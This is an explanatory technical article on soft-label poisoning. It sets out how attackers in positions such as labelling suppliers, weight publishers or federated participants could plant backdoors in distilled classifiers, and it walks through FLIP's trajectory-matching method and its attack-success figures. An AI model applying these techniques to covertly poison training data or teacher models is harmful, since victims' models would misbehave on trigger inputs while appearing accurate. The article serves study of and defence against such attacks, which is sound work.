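# Soft-label poisoning and how it transfers through knowledge distillation

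## What is a soft label, and who is in a position to tamper with one?

Soft-label poisoning is an attack on the training of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes. Each training example pairs an input with a target. The target usually names one class, but it can also be a soft label, which is a list of probabilities, one for every class. Someone who can change those probabilities can change what the model learns without altering the inputs. Soft labels are routine in knowledge distillation, where a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model.

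### Labels, logits and temperature

Suppose a classifier has three classes, dog, wolf and truck, and its input is a photograph of a husky. A hard label names one class, so the label "dog" is the vector (1, 0, 0). A soft label gives a probability to every class, say (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), which indicates that the husky looks rather like a wolf and hardly like a truck. Any list of non-negative numbers, one per class, that sums to 1 is a valid soft label. The class with the largest probability is the top class, here still dog. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) already contrasts soft labels with "hard class labels" in this sense. A soft label produced by a teacher model is usually called a soft target.

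Replacing (1, 0, 0) with (0, 0, 1) is a label flip. A soft edit can be much smaller, for instance from (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) to (0.62, 0.27, 0.11). An edit's moved mass is the amount of probability it takes off the true class. The moved mass is 1 for the flip and 0.10 for the soft edit, which leaves dog, the true class, as the top class.

A neural network arrives at its probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

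pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Logits of 4, 3 and 0 give the husky's soft label above. At T = 4, the same logits give roughly (0.47, 0.36, 0.17). The classes stay in the same order, but the probability of truck rises from 1% to 17%.

Training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy, −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, between the target p and the model's current prediction q. A hard label leaves only one term in this sum, while a soft label gives every class a term. At T = 1, the push on each logit is pᵢ − qᵢ. Suppose the model currently predicts 0.60 dog, 0.30 wolf and 0.10 truck for the husky. The hard label pushes dog up by 0.40 and the other two down. The soft label pushes dog up by 0.12, wolf down by 0.03 and truck down by 0.09. The edited soft label pushes truck up by 0.01, although its top class is still dog. This push is tiny, but training repeats it, and an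 attacker can coordinate many of them.

### Distillation

The standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The teacher processes a collection of inputs, the transfer set, at a raised temperature, and the student trains at that same temperature to match the resulting soft targets. Where true labels exist, the student trains on those as well. With H for cross-entropy, the loss for one example is

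L = w · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − w) · H(true label, student at 1)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts. The factor T² compensates for the gradients from the soft targets, which shrink as 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would also change the balance between the two terms. Many papers, including *BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025), use a Kullback–Leibler divergence as the first term. This differs from the cross-entropy only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student, so the training is the same. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

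Soft labels help because they carry more information per example than a class name. They show which wrong answers are nearly right and therefore, according to *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), which class boundaries an image lies close to. They also make the gradient vary less between examples, so a student can often learn from less data and at a higher learning rate.

The effect can be large. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It made 146 test errors when trained on hard labels and 74 when trained on soft targets from a larger network at a temperature of 20. The larger network, the teacher, made 67. In a second experiment, they removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still classified 98.6% of the test 3s correctly after they raised its bias towards that class. They tuned the increase on the test set, so the figure is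 slightly optimistic. The student had learned about 3s from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits. This result matters for poisoning because it shows that soft labels can teach a student about inputs that appear nowhere in its training data.

Two features of the recipe make the student more exposed: the temperature and the weight w on the soft labels. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 to which the teacher assigns a probability of one in a million of being a 3. At a temperature of 1, that number has almost no influence on training. At 20, the probability of a 3 works out to half that of a 2, so entries that look like rounding error in the teacher's ordinary output have a real effect on what the student learns. Hinton and colleagues also generally got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels, which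 means the student learns mostly from the teacher. The transfer set may even have no true labels, in which case w is 1 and no term in the loss counteracts a bad vector.

### What poisoning is for, and how to measure it

Poisoning means manipulating training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts the attacks by aim. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify only particular inputs that the attacker has picked. Backdoor poisoning makes the model give a class the attacker chose when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, and work normally otherwise. The 2023 taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, lists the same three types (the first as "availability" poisoning) and has a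 separate category for model poisoning, in which the attacker interferes with the model itself.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that an attacker can create a backdoor by changing only the class labels of training images. The survey's definition of a backdoor attack is too narrow to cover this, because it requires the attacker to add training samples that contain the trigger. For years, most researchers had also assumed that a backdoor needs altered images as well as altered labels. The paper's main results are for FLIP, which changes hard labels, but it also presents a soft-label version called softFLIP.

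Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Attack success is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the attacker's class. Jha and colleagues abbreviate these as CTA and PTA, and other papers call attack success ASR. An attacker wants both to be high, since a user who sees clean accuracy collapse will discard the model. According to Hershkovitz's *Data Poisoning Primer* (2026), a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, an attack is usually considered stealthy if it reduces clean performance by no more than about 1%.

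Attack success is the easier of the two to misread. It depends on which images receive the trigger. In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues count only pictures of trucks, and the attack gets weaker when they trigger images from every other class. Attack success should also be compared with the result for an untampered model, because some triggers disturb an image so strongly that they fool even that model. Wang and Zhao argue that several published attacks on distillation owe much of their success to this effect. In the FLIP experiments, models trained with no labels changed assigned at most 0.3% of triggered images to the attacker's class.

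### Four positions of access

**A labelling supplier** writes the targets directly. The supplier receives the user's inputs and returns labels for them, but cannot change the images, the student's architecture or the training. Jha and colleagues have crowdsourcing in mind. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk annotated the more than 14 million images of ImageNet, and anyone could sign up. A supplier who returns whole vectors has far more freedom to tamper than a worker in the crowdsourcing scenario, who can return only a class name.

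The user can read every vector next to its input and can pay someone else to relabel a sample. This position is the most open to inspection of the four, but a second annotator can reliably catch only obvious errors, such as a truck labeled as a deer. Nobody can say with authority that a husky is 0.27 wolf and not 0.20.

Hershkovitz, citing the FLIP paper, suggests that a coordinated group of 3–5% of annotators could alter a model's behaviour. That is an extrapolation, because FLIP's percentages refer to labels, not annotators. FLIP changed 2% of labels in its headline result, and with one of the triggers 0.6% was enough for 95.3% attack success. But it used optimisation to choose those labels from the whole dataset, and the attack weakens as the attacker knows less of the training data. A few workers who see only the images assigned to them would have a harder job.

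**A publisher of teacher weights** trains a model and uploads it to a public repository such as Hugging Face, where others download it to distil from. In Wang and Zhao's account, the attacker fully controls the teacher's architecture, training data and optimisation, but has no control after the upload and does not know who will download the model, what student they will train, or what temperature and images they will use. Wang and Zhao assume only that the victim's images resemble the attacker's. Some earlier attacks relied on the much stronger assumption that both sides used the same dataset.

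The victim holds the complete weights here and can run any input through them, measure accuracy and inspect the resulting soft labels. This access doesn't guarantee that the victim understands the weights. Repositories scan uploaded files for malicious code, but a file with a backdoor encoded in its weights can pass the scan because a backdoor is learned behaviour and involves no suspicious code.

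A service that returns probabilities does not reveal its weights. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who gives a dataset to an untrusted company, which trains a model on it and then offers that model through queries. The customer can check little beyond the model's accuracy on held-out data. Someone who trains a student model on the answers is in the same position. They have a record of their queries and the answers, but they cannot confirm that one fixed model produced all of those answers. The service could recognise certain inputs and answer them differently. Recognising them would be easy if the customer had supplied the dataset.

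**A participant in joint training** is one of many contributors to a shared model. In federated learning, the common version, each participant trains on private data and sends only an update to a central server. Hershkovitz notes that a malicious participant can send a poisoned update and that the server cannot inspect the data behind it. That attack targets the model's weights. In some schemes, participants instead pool soft labels for a common set of inputs, and an attacker controls one of the many sets of labels. The server can compare these sets if it receives them individually, but it still cannot check how they were produced.

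### Edited vectors and honest outputs

These positions matter mainly because they allow two different kinds of attack, and it is easy to run the two together.

In the first kind, the attacker optimises the soft labels directly. The attacker knows all or much of the input data and chooses a vector for each known input so that a student trained on the whole set learns the planted behaviour. These vectors need not be any model's actual predictions. A labelling supplier or a dishonest service can do this.

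In the second kind of attack, the attacker compromises the teacher, whose outputs are then exactly what its weights compute, with no later editing. A publisher of weights can use only this kind. It is difficult because anything meant to reach the student has to show up in the teacher's answers to ordinary images that the attacker has never seen. Wang and Zhao suspect that when someone trains a backdoor into a teacher in the usual way, the teacher's answers on clean images carry almost no sign of it, which would leave the student with nothing to pick up. A service or a participant who sends soft labels can use either kind of attack.

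The FLIP paper shows how the two get mixed up. Jha and colleagues describe a distillation scenario in which an attacker shares a corrupted teacher, but in their softFLIP experiments the attacker returns a separately optimised vector for each training image. They also tested an ordinary backdoored teacher, which passed on almost none of its backdoor. softFLIP is therefore good evidence about suppliers and services that can write any labels they like. It does not establish that a publisher could do the same, because a publisher would first have to find weights that produce such vectors on someone else's images.

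### Cases outside the laboratory

There is no well-known case of soft-label poisoning outside a laboratory. Of the four "real-world" cases in Hershkovitz, two are research demonstrations. The other two involve text. One is Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, and the other is the Pravda network, which plants pro-Kremlin material where language models may pick it up. The nearest case to label tampering is one that Cinà and colleagues mention, in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels to Google's image search under the tag "Jewish baby strollers". These false tags were closer to hard labels than to soft ones.

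Attackers already upload ordinary malware disguised as models, the same route someone could use to publish a backdoored teacher. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an upload discovered on 30 March 2026 that posed as a language model. It contained no real weights, only a 10.2 KB file that gave an outsider control of the machine that loaded it. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and no scanner on the site had flagged it by then. This is a reason to doubt repository checks in general, but it is not evidence that anyone is circulating backdoored teachers.

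The lack of cases is hard to interpret. A lesser-known case could be recorded in a register such as the AI Incident Database. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a security vendor's page, reports no incidence figure for any kind of data poisoning in its analyst and survey sources. A successful backdoor also leaves accuracy on clean inputs almost unchanged, so a victim might have no reason to look for one.

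## What can an attacker do with a probability vector that a label flip cannot do?

FLIP showed that label flips are enough to plant a backdoor. An attacker who can write whole probability vectors can also spread influence over many examples, so that no single label looks wrong, and can steer training more precisely. At least in the simplest models, though, vectors have no more influence on training than flips that move the same amount of probability. All of this follows from how a label enters the training gradient.

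### The gradient is the prediction minus the label

With target p, prediction q and logits z, the cross-entropy loss is −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ. At a temperature of 1, the softmax gives log qᵢ = zᵢ − log Σₖ exp(zₖ). The entries of p sum to 1, so substituting this into the loss leaves

L = −Σᵢ pᵢ zᵢ + log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The derivative of the first term with respect to zⱼ is −pⱼ. The derivative of the second is exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ), which is qⱼ. Therefore

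∂L/∂zⱼ = qⱼ − pⱼ

Training moves the model against the gradient, which is why the push on each logit in the husky example was pⱼ − qⱼ.

If an attacker adds a vector d to the label, the gradient changes by −d, whatever the model predicts. Flipping the husky's hard label from dog to truck changes the gradient by (1, 0, −1). Moving 0.10 from dog to truck changes it by (0.10, 0, −0.10), which is a tenth as much in the same direction. The gradient with respect to the network's weights also changes a tenth as much in the same direction, because the chain rule multiplies each qⱼ − pⱼ by the derivative of zⱼ with respect to a weight, and that derivative depends on the image and the current network but not on the label.

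The temperature and the teacher's weight in the distillation loss don't alter the comparison. At temperature T and weight w, the push from the soft target is wT(pⱼ − qⱼ), where q is the prediction at that temperature. A high temperature therefore strengthens a direct edit to the vector and a label flip by the same factor. True labels dilute both. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar, 2026) uses the linearity of cross-entropy to merge the two loss terms into one. If both terms use the same temperature, the student in effect trains on the single label w · (teacher's vector) + (1 − w) · (true label). With w = 0.5, an edit that moves 0.36 of probability in the teacher's vector moves only 0.18 in this merged label.

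The derivation assumed that the entries of p sum to 1. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues, 2025) shows that if they sum to S instead, the gradient is S·qⱼ − pⱼ. A supplier could therefore double an example's contribution to the student's gradient by doubling every entry of its vector, which a label flip cannot do. Checking that the entries are non-negative and sum to 1 prevents this.

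For valid labels, the entries of the gradient always sum to zero, and *Distillation with Errors* (2026) proves this for any differentiable loss applied to a softmax. The entries of the edit d also sum to zero, so any soft edit is a set of transfers from one class to another, each of them a scaled-down flip. Some of these transfers are impossible with hard labels. For example, changing the husky's soft label from (0.72, 0.27, 0.01) to (0.72, 0.17, 0.11) moves 0.10 of probability from wolf to truck and leaves dog, the true class, unchanged. The student gets the same extra push towards truck as it would if the 0.10 came from dog.

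### A soft edit as a fraction of a flip

Training on a soft label p gives the same average gradient as drawing one class at random with the probabilities in p and training on that class as a hard label. The hard labels average to p over many draws, and the gradient is linear in the label, so their gradients average to q − p, the gradient for the soft label. A soft label with 0.10 on truck therefore acts, on average, like a hard label that is truck one time in ten.

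Anshumann and colleagues proved this for any sampling scheme that is right on average, and checked it on a real network. They wanted to train small language models from stored teacher outputs, whose classes are tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of about 100,000. For one batch, they compared the gradient from full soft labels with the gradient from sampled labels that each contained about 12 distinct tokens. The two gradients had the same length and pointed 4° apart. Keeping only the teacher's 12 most probable tokens gave a gradient 58° off and 2.4 times too long, because this method always drops the small probabilities.

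*Under-confidence Backdoors Are Resilient and Stealthy Backdoors* (2022) describes a backdoor attack that works by sampling. The attacker adds a trigger to an image and changes its label to the target class only with a certain probability. In the conventional attack, that probability is 1. The sampling attack also alters images, so it isn't label-only, but it achieves a fractional label change using only hard labels.

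The equivalence holds for averages, but individual draws can differ widely from them. If an attacker moves 0.10 of the probability to truck on each of ten examples, sampling hard labels gives one truck label on average, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting none. For a single example, the standard deviation of the sampled truck entry is 0.3, three times the attacker's intended 0.10, whereas the soft label gives exactly 0.10 at every step. Honest distillation benefits from the same effect. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) traces it to the law of total variance, because replacing sampled labels with the probabilities behind them removes one source of randomness. Morad and colleagues show that both kinds of label have the same best solution if the student can represent the true class probabilities. At that solution, every example's gradient is zero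 when training uses the exact probabilities, but hard labels leave some noise, so the student's parameters keep fluctuating around it.

The effect of a full training run can also differ from what a single step suggests. An example with 0.10 on truck stops raising the model's truck probability once it reaches 0.10, whereas a flipped label keeps raising it towards 1, which a softmax never quite reaches. A large network may memorise a fixed wrong label, so "a tenth of a flip" describes the effect on a single step and not necessarily the final effect.

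### A case that can be solved exactly

Kernel ridge regression is a model simple enough to give the final effect of an edit without any training run. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), a paper on data poisoning, writes the model's score for an input x as

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = (K + nλI)⁻¹ y

Here y holds the n training labels, K holds the similarities between all pairs of training inputs, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the model smooths over individual labels. Rearranging gives

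f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ yᵢ, with a = (K + nλI)⁻¹ k(x)

where k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input. The score is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights aᵢ depend only on the inputs. The weight aᵢ is the influence of training example i on the test input. With several classes, the model computes one such sum per class, using that class's entry from every label. Moving an amount m of probability onto the target class in example i therefore raises the target score by exactly aᵢ · m.

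The formula is much the same when an attacker adds an example instead of editing one. *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) derives the resulting change in a test prediction as a similarity factor multiplied by the difference between the new example's label and the model's existing prediction for that example, so the change is again linear in the label.

Kernel regression is informative about neural networks because, as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, training it on a regularised squared error becomes equivalent to kernel regression with a particular kernel, the neural tangent kernel. The formula in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) shows that the predictions are linear in the labels even partway through training. Real networks have finite width and usually train on cross-entropy. Their gradients are linear in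 the labels at each step, but their final predictions are not, so the exact results below are only a guide to real networks.

### Ten examples

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. An attacker wants to raise the target-class score of one triggered test image. Ten training examples, none of them from the target class, have these influences on that score:

0.20, 0.16, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10, 0.08, 0.08, 0.06, 0.06, 0.04

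All ten examples begin with correct hard labels. If the attacker flips the two most influential labels to the target class, the score rises by 0.20 + 0.16 = 0.36, and the total probability mass moved is 2. The attacker can instead move 0.36 of the probability mass in each of the ten labels to the target class. Because the influences sum to 1, the score again rises by 0.36, but the total mass moved is 3.6. The true class keeps 0.64 in every label, so it remains the top class.

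Intermediate attacks are also possible. If the attacker may move at most 0.49 of the probability on each example, the attack that moves the least in total moves 0.49 on each of the five most influential examples and 0.335 on a sixth.

| Largest change to one label | Examples edited | Total moved mass | Top classes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (flips) | 2 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.49 | 6 | 2.79 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 10 | 3.60 | 0 |

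Each row raises the target score by 0.36. The flips require the least moved mass because they use only the most influential examples. Suppose an attacker has moved some probability on the example with influence 0.04. Shifting 0.10 of it to the example with influence 0.20 would gain 0.10 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.016 without changing the total moved mass. Such swaps keep raising the score until the most influential example is completely flipped, and the attacker can then start on the next one. If the labels start out hard and correct, the best attack for a fixed total moved mass and a linear objective therefore consists of whole flips and at most one partial edit. Soft labels let the attacker make a smaller visible change to each example, but the same gain then requires a larger total moved mass.

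Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) reach the same rule from the defender's side in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. They wanted to calculate how many label flips a very wide network can withstand. For two classes, they show that the optimal attack first flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. With more classes, the target class has to beat each of the others, and finding the smallest set of flips that moves a prediction to one chosen class becomes NP-hard, so no fast exact method is known.

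Soft labels make this problem easier for the attacker to solve, even when the attack itself hardly needs them. When labels can take fractional values, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly. The solution still consists mostly of whole flips. With ten classes, there is always an optimal solution in which at most nine examples have split labels.

Total moved mass may not be what limits an attacker, though, since someone who supplies every vector can edit many as easily as a few. FLIP's main attack changed 1,000 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, for a moved mass of 1,000. Moving 0.49 on every label would give a total of 24,500 without changing any top class. Most of those labels would have little or no influence on the triggered images, so the total shows how much an attacker could change, not whether the attack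 would succeed. Still, a user who only counts changed top classes would miss a very large intervention.

An attacker can move less probability without changing the top class when the honest label is already soft. In the husky's label, (0.72, 0.27, 0.01), the attacker can move only about 0.35 from the first class to truck before truck becomes the top class.

### Matching a gradient

In the ten-example attack, the attacker only wanted to push one score as high as possible. Attacks on neural networks often require more precision. In FLIP, the attacker uses a method called trajectory matching to look for labels that make a training step on clean images resemble a step on conventionally poisoned data. The attacker is then aiming for a particular gradient, so overshooting it is also an error.

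With a hard label, each image can contribute only one of a fixed set of vectors to the batch gradient, one vector per class. A soft label allows any weighted average of them. If the attacker wants to push as far as possible in one direction, the best choice is always one of the original vectors, which is why soft labels gave no stronger push in the ten-example case. Averages help when the attacker wants a point between the vectors, which a single hard label can't reach. For example, if every available flip adds 0.20 in some direction and the attacker needs 0.30, one flip gives 0.20 and two give 0.40, but a soft edit can give 0.30. In a batch of 200 images with ten classes, the attacker can freely set 1,800 numbers in the labels, nine per image. A typical network has far more weights than that, so the attacker still can't produce most gradients.

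A probability vector's advantage over label flips should shrink as the number of images grows, because a well-chosen mixture of many flips can approximate the vector on average. The advantage should be largest with few images or many classes. This pattern fits results from dataset distillation, which tries to replace a large training set with a tiny synthetic one. *Dataset Distillation using Neural Feature Regression* (2022) reports that synthetic images train a model to 7.5% accuracy on ImageNet when their labels are optimised too, against 1.6% when the labels stay fixed. On handwritten digits with one image per class, optimising the labels made no real difference (92.5% against 93.0%), and the paper concludes that it may be unnecessary for CIFAR-10 as well. Neither result involves an attacker, but they suggest caution about using ten-class experiments to judge how much soft labels help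 an attacker in general.

In *Flexible Dataset Distillation*, Bohdal, Yang and Hospedales (2020) took a small, fixed set of images of English letters and optimised only their soft labels, whose classes were Japanese characters. A new model trained on these letters and labels learned to recognise some Japanese characters, although it had never seen one in training. Their analysis of a simple two-class model explains how. Each update to a label is proportional to the similarity between the English letter and a real example from the target task, multiplied by the model's current error on that example. The character "ya" has no English counterpart, but a model could learn it if letters that look a little like it, such as X and R, each carry part of its label. A backdoor could work in a similar way, with clean images that weakly resemble the trigger each carrying a little of the target class.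 Unlike Bohdal and colleagues, an attacker would also need labels that look right and teach the original task.

FLIP's optimisation gives more direct evidence. Jha and colleagues gave clean images optimised soft labels and compared the resulting gradient with those from ordinary clean data and conventionally poisoned data. In the early batches, the soft-label gradient pointed in nearly the same direction as the clean one. After about 200 batches, just under one pass through the data, it switched abruptly towards the poisoned one. The researchers describe the labels as "scaling" the gradients of clean images in the right directions. This analysis concerns soft labels, before FLIP rounds them to hard ones. The rounded labels still produced a strong backdoor, so fine control over the labels helped to find the attack but wasn't essential for delivering it.

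Fine control also lets an attacker work on a class that is neither the source nor the target. *Partner in Crime* (2024) describes an attack on federated learning in which a malicious participant puts soft labels on intermediate classes to shift the boundary between the source and target classes. The paper presents this as a stealthy way to cause the misclassification.

### Protecting clean accuracy

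Soft edits may also do less damage to clean accuracy, which depends only on which class scores highest. Suppose a student fits its training labels closely. In the ten-example illustration, a test image almost identical to one of the two flipped examples would probably be misclassified. One almost identical to a soft-edited example would score about 0.64 for its true class and 0.36 for the target, so the student would still classify it correctly. The small contributions from all ten soft-edited examples still add up on the triggered image. If all ten show trucks, the triggered image's truck score also falls by 0.36, and the gap between truck and the target class closes by 0.72.

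Soft edits can reduce clean accuracy, because they narrow the margin on every image near an edited example, and images already close to a boundary can cross it. But the damage from flips is well documented. In Jha and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with a sinusoidal trigger, a faint wave pattern over the whole image, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with no flips to 90.7% with 1,000 and 89.9% with 1,500. An attacker with hard labels can limit the damage only by flipping fewer examples, while a softFLIP attacker can also mix some of the correct hard label into each vector. Because the gradient is linear in the label, a true-label weight of 0.8 cuts every edit to a fifth of its size while keeping its direction.

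Good soft labels may also raise accuracy enough to hide some of the harm. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, reports that the best teacher for distillation is the one whose outputs are closest to the true class probabilities, which isn't always the most accurate teacher. An attacker could start from such a teacher's outputs and make small edits. Morad and colleagues find that imperfect probabilities still train a student better than hard labels if the errors are small enough. Their main analysis assumes that the errors average to zero, whereas an attacker's edits would all favour the target class. The student could therefore learn the bias while keeping much of the benefit of soft labels.

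## How are poisoned label distributions computed?

An attacker has to choose labels before the model they are meant to influence is trained. In the kernel regression example, a formula gave each label's effect on the trained model. Neural networks have no such formula, so the attacker needs another way to work out which labels will plant a backdoor. In FLIP, Jha and colleagues trained a backdoored model in the ordinary way, then looked for labels that would reproduce its training when attached to clean images.

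### Two nested problems

Jha and colleagues first write down what the attacker would ideally solve:

maximise over y: AttackSuccess(θ(y)) + λ · CleanAccuracy(θ(y))

where θ(y) = the weights θ that minimise Loss(θ; clean images, y)

Here y is the full list of labels. The second line is the user's problem, which is ordinary training on the labels they receive. The first line is the attacker's problem, which depends on the result of that training. The number λ sets how much the attacker values clean accuracy relative to attack success.

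Trial and error is hopeless, because 50,000 images in ten classes have 10^50,000 possible sets of hard labels, and testing just one set takes a complete training run. Soft labels offer a way in. They vary continuously, so the attacker can ask how the finished model would change if one probability rose slightly, and then adjust all the probabilities at once in the helpful direction. (Attack success is a count, so the attacker would replace it with something smooth, such as the loss on triggered images.)

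That derivative is hard to compute because a label affects the weights every time its image comes up in training, and each of those effects passes through all the later steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call the derivative of a training run's outcome with respect to its inputs a metagradient in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. The direct way to compute one is to store the intermediate result of every operation in the run, which by their estimate takes terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits. Another method saves only the model's state after each step and works backwards from the end, but this still takes too much storage for large models. Either method yields only one gradient per run, so the attacker has to repeat the run after each adjustment to the labels.

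Memory is one obstacle, but Engstrom and colleagues also found that the metagradients of standard training routines were often infinite and generally didn't help with optimisation, because the outcome of training doesn't vary smoothly with the data. They had to redesign the training routine as well as the algorithm.

### How FLIP avoids the full computation

Jha and colleagues replaced the question "where will training end up?" with "which way does the next step go?" Their method has three stages.

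The attacker first trains a backdoored model, called an expert, on conventionally poisoned data. In the main experiments, the attacker wants trucks with a trigger to be classified as deer, so the expert's training set contains all the clean images plus a copy of every truck with the trigger added and the label changed to deer. The attacker saves the expert's weights at many points during training and never shares the model.

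In the second stage, trajectory matching, the attacker picks one of the saved points, with weights θₖ, and takes two separate training steps from it. One step uses the poisoned batch and leads to θₖ₊₁. The other uses the same batch with the trigger removed from every image and with soft labels in place of the original ones, and it leads to φₖ₊₁. The attacker then adjusts the soft labels to reduce

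Loss = ‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖²

The numerator is the squared distance between the two endpoints. The denominator is the squared length of the expert's step, and dividing by it keeps early training, where steps are much larger, from dominating the result. A two-class sketch in Jha and colleagues' conference slides shows hard labels of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) becoming (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3).

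For plain gradient steps, the loss simplifies to ‖p − u‖² / ‖p‖², where p is the gradient from the poisoned batch and u is the gradient from the clean images with the new labels. The step size cancels because both steps start from the same weights and use the same step size. If u is r times as long as p and the angle between them is a, the loss equals 1 + r² − 2r·cos a. The loss is 0 when the two gradients match exactly. It is 1 when the labels leave the weights unchanged (r = 0), and also when the step has the right length but points 60° off. The attacker therefore has to get both direction and length right.

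This problem is also far easier than the original one. Because u is linear in the labels, the loss is quadratic in the label probabilities, and so is its average over all the saved points. Fitting the labels is therefore a least-squares problem, which has no bad local optima. FLIP instead adjusts logits and puts them through a softmax, which keeps every label vector a valid probability distribution but allows bad local optima. Jha and colleagues estimate that an attacker could train one expert and compute a set of labels in just under an hour on a single graphics processor.

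The attacker has no direct check on the finished model. If the loss were exactly zero at every step, a user who started from the expert's initial weights and saw the same batches would reproduce the expert exactly. In practice the match is imperfect, so the user's model drifts away from the expert's path. Jha and colleagues expected this drift to stay manageable as long as training isn't too chaotic, but they didn't prove it. They match only the early part of the expert's training, because its later weights are further from any the user's model will pass through. Early training contains most of what the attack needs. With 1,000 flips, the attack success rate was 12.1% when they matched an expert with random weights and 85.0% when they matched an expert's first pass through the data.

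The third stage turns the soft labels into flips. The attacker scores each image by subtracting the logit of its true class from its largest logit among the wrong classes. The attacker then flips the labels of the highest-scoring images to the wrong class with the largest logit and leaves all other labels correct. The number of flips replaces the λ from the original problem in controlling the trade-off. Jha and colleagues also tried adding a penalty that favours soft labels with few changes, so that less would be lost in rounding, but it made little or no difference.

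This procedure doesn't require the flips to be trucks relabelled as deer. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) found that 1,297 of 1,500 flips were on trucks and 1,209 carried the label deer, so a few hundred involved other classes.

### Why untouched images can carry the signal

The user's model can learn to respond to the trigger, even though the trigger never appears in its training data, because of how a batch of images combines into one update.

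Consider the last layer of a network. It represents each image as a list of features, and the deer score is a weighted sum of them. A training step changes the deer weights by an amount proportional to

Σᵢ (deer entry of label i − predicted deer probability of i) × (features of i)

The update is a weighted sum of directions determined by the images, and the labels set the weights, which can be positive or negative.

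Here is an invented example with two features, "truck" and "stripes". Truck A has faintly ribbed sides and features (1, 0.3). Truck B is unusually smooth, with features (1, −0.3). The model currently gives both a 0.2 probability of being a deer. If the attacker sets the deer entry to 0.4 for A and 0 for B, the update to the deer weights is proportional to

0.2 × (1, 0.3) − 0.2 × (1, −0.3) = (0, 0.12)

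The truck feature cancels out, leaving only stripes. If a wave-pattern trigger gives a truck the features (1, 2), its deer score rises by 0.24 units, while A's rises by 0.036 and B's falls by 0.036. Training on both clean trucks has made the model associate stripes with deer, with little effect on how it scores ordinary trucks.

A real network has many layers and far more features, but the gradient analysis in the FLIP paper is consistent with this account. The optimised labels switch abruptly from matching the clean gradient to matching the poisoned one only after the network has had time to form useful features. As training continues, the network's internal representations of the relabelled images also start to merge with those of real deer. Jha and colleagues add that the expert's gradients already balance the backdoor against normal accuracy, because the expert learned both together.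 Labels that imitate those gradients keep that balance, so the matching loss needs no separate term for clean accuracy.

Raw pixel similarity is a less effective way to choose which labels to flip. Jha and colleagues tested a rule that flips the labels of the images whose pixels correlate most with the trigger. With 1,000 flips, it reached 17.9% attack success, hardly better than flipping the labels of random truck images.

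### What hard flips achieve

The main results are for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-32, a small network, with ten trained models per entry. All figures in the table are percentages. The clean accuracy column is for FLIP with the wave trigger, and the last column gives results for an attacker who uses the same trigger but relabels trucks at random.

| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success, wave | Corner patches | Three pixels | Random trucks, wave |
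|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| 150 | 92.26 | 12.4 | 28.4 | 3.3 | – |
| 300 | 92.09 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 6.0 | – |
| 500 | 91.73 | 87.2 | 99.6 | 10.8 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.68 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.87 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |

Jha and colleagues got 99.4% attack success by flipping 1,000 of 50,000 labels, which lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Random relabelling lowers clean accuracy by about as much, to 90.95%, but achieves only 16.2% attack success. The optimisation therefore makes each flip much more useful to the attacker, who then needs fewer of them, but it doesn't make each flip less harmful to the model.

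Random relabelling eventually reaches 94.9% with 5,000 flips, but this number is misleading because the model probably calls almost any truck a deer, with or without a trigger. CIFAR-10 has exactly 5,000 training images of trucks, so 5,000 flips label every one of them as a deer. Clean accuracy falls to 82.97%, roughly the drop expected if the model got one of the ten classes entirely wrong.

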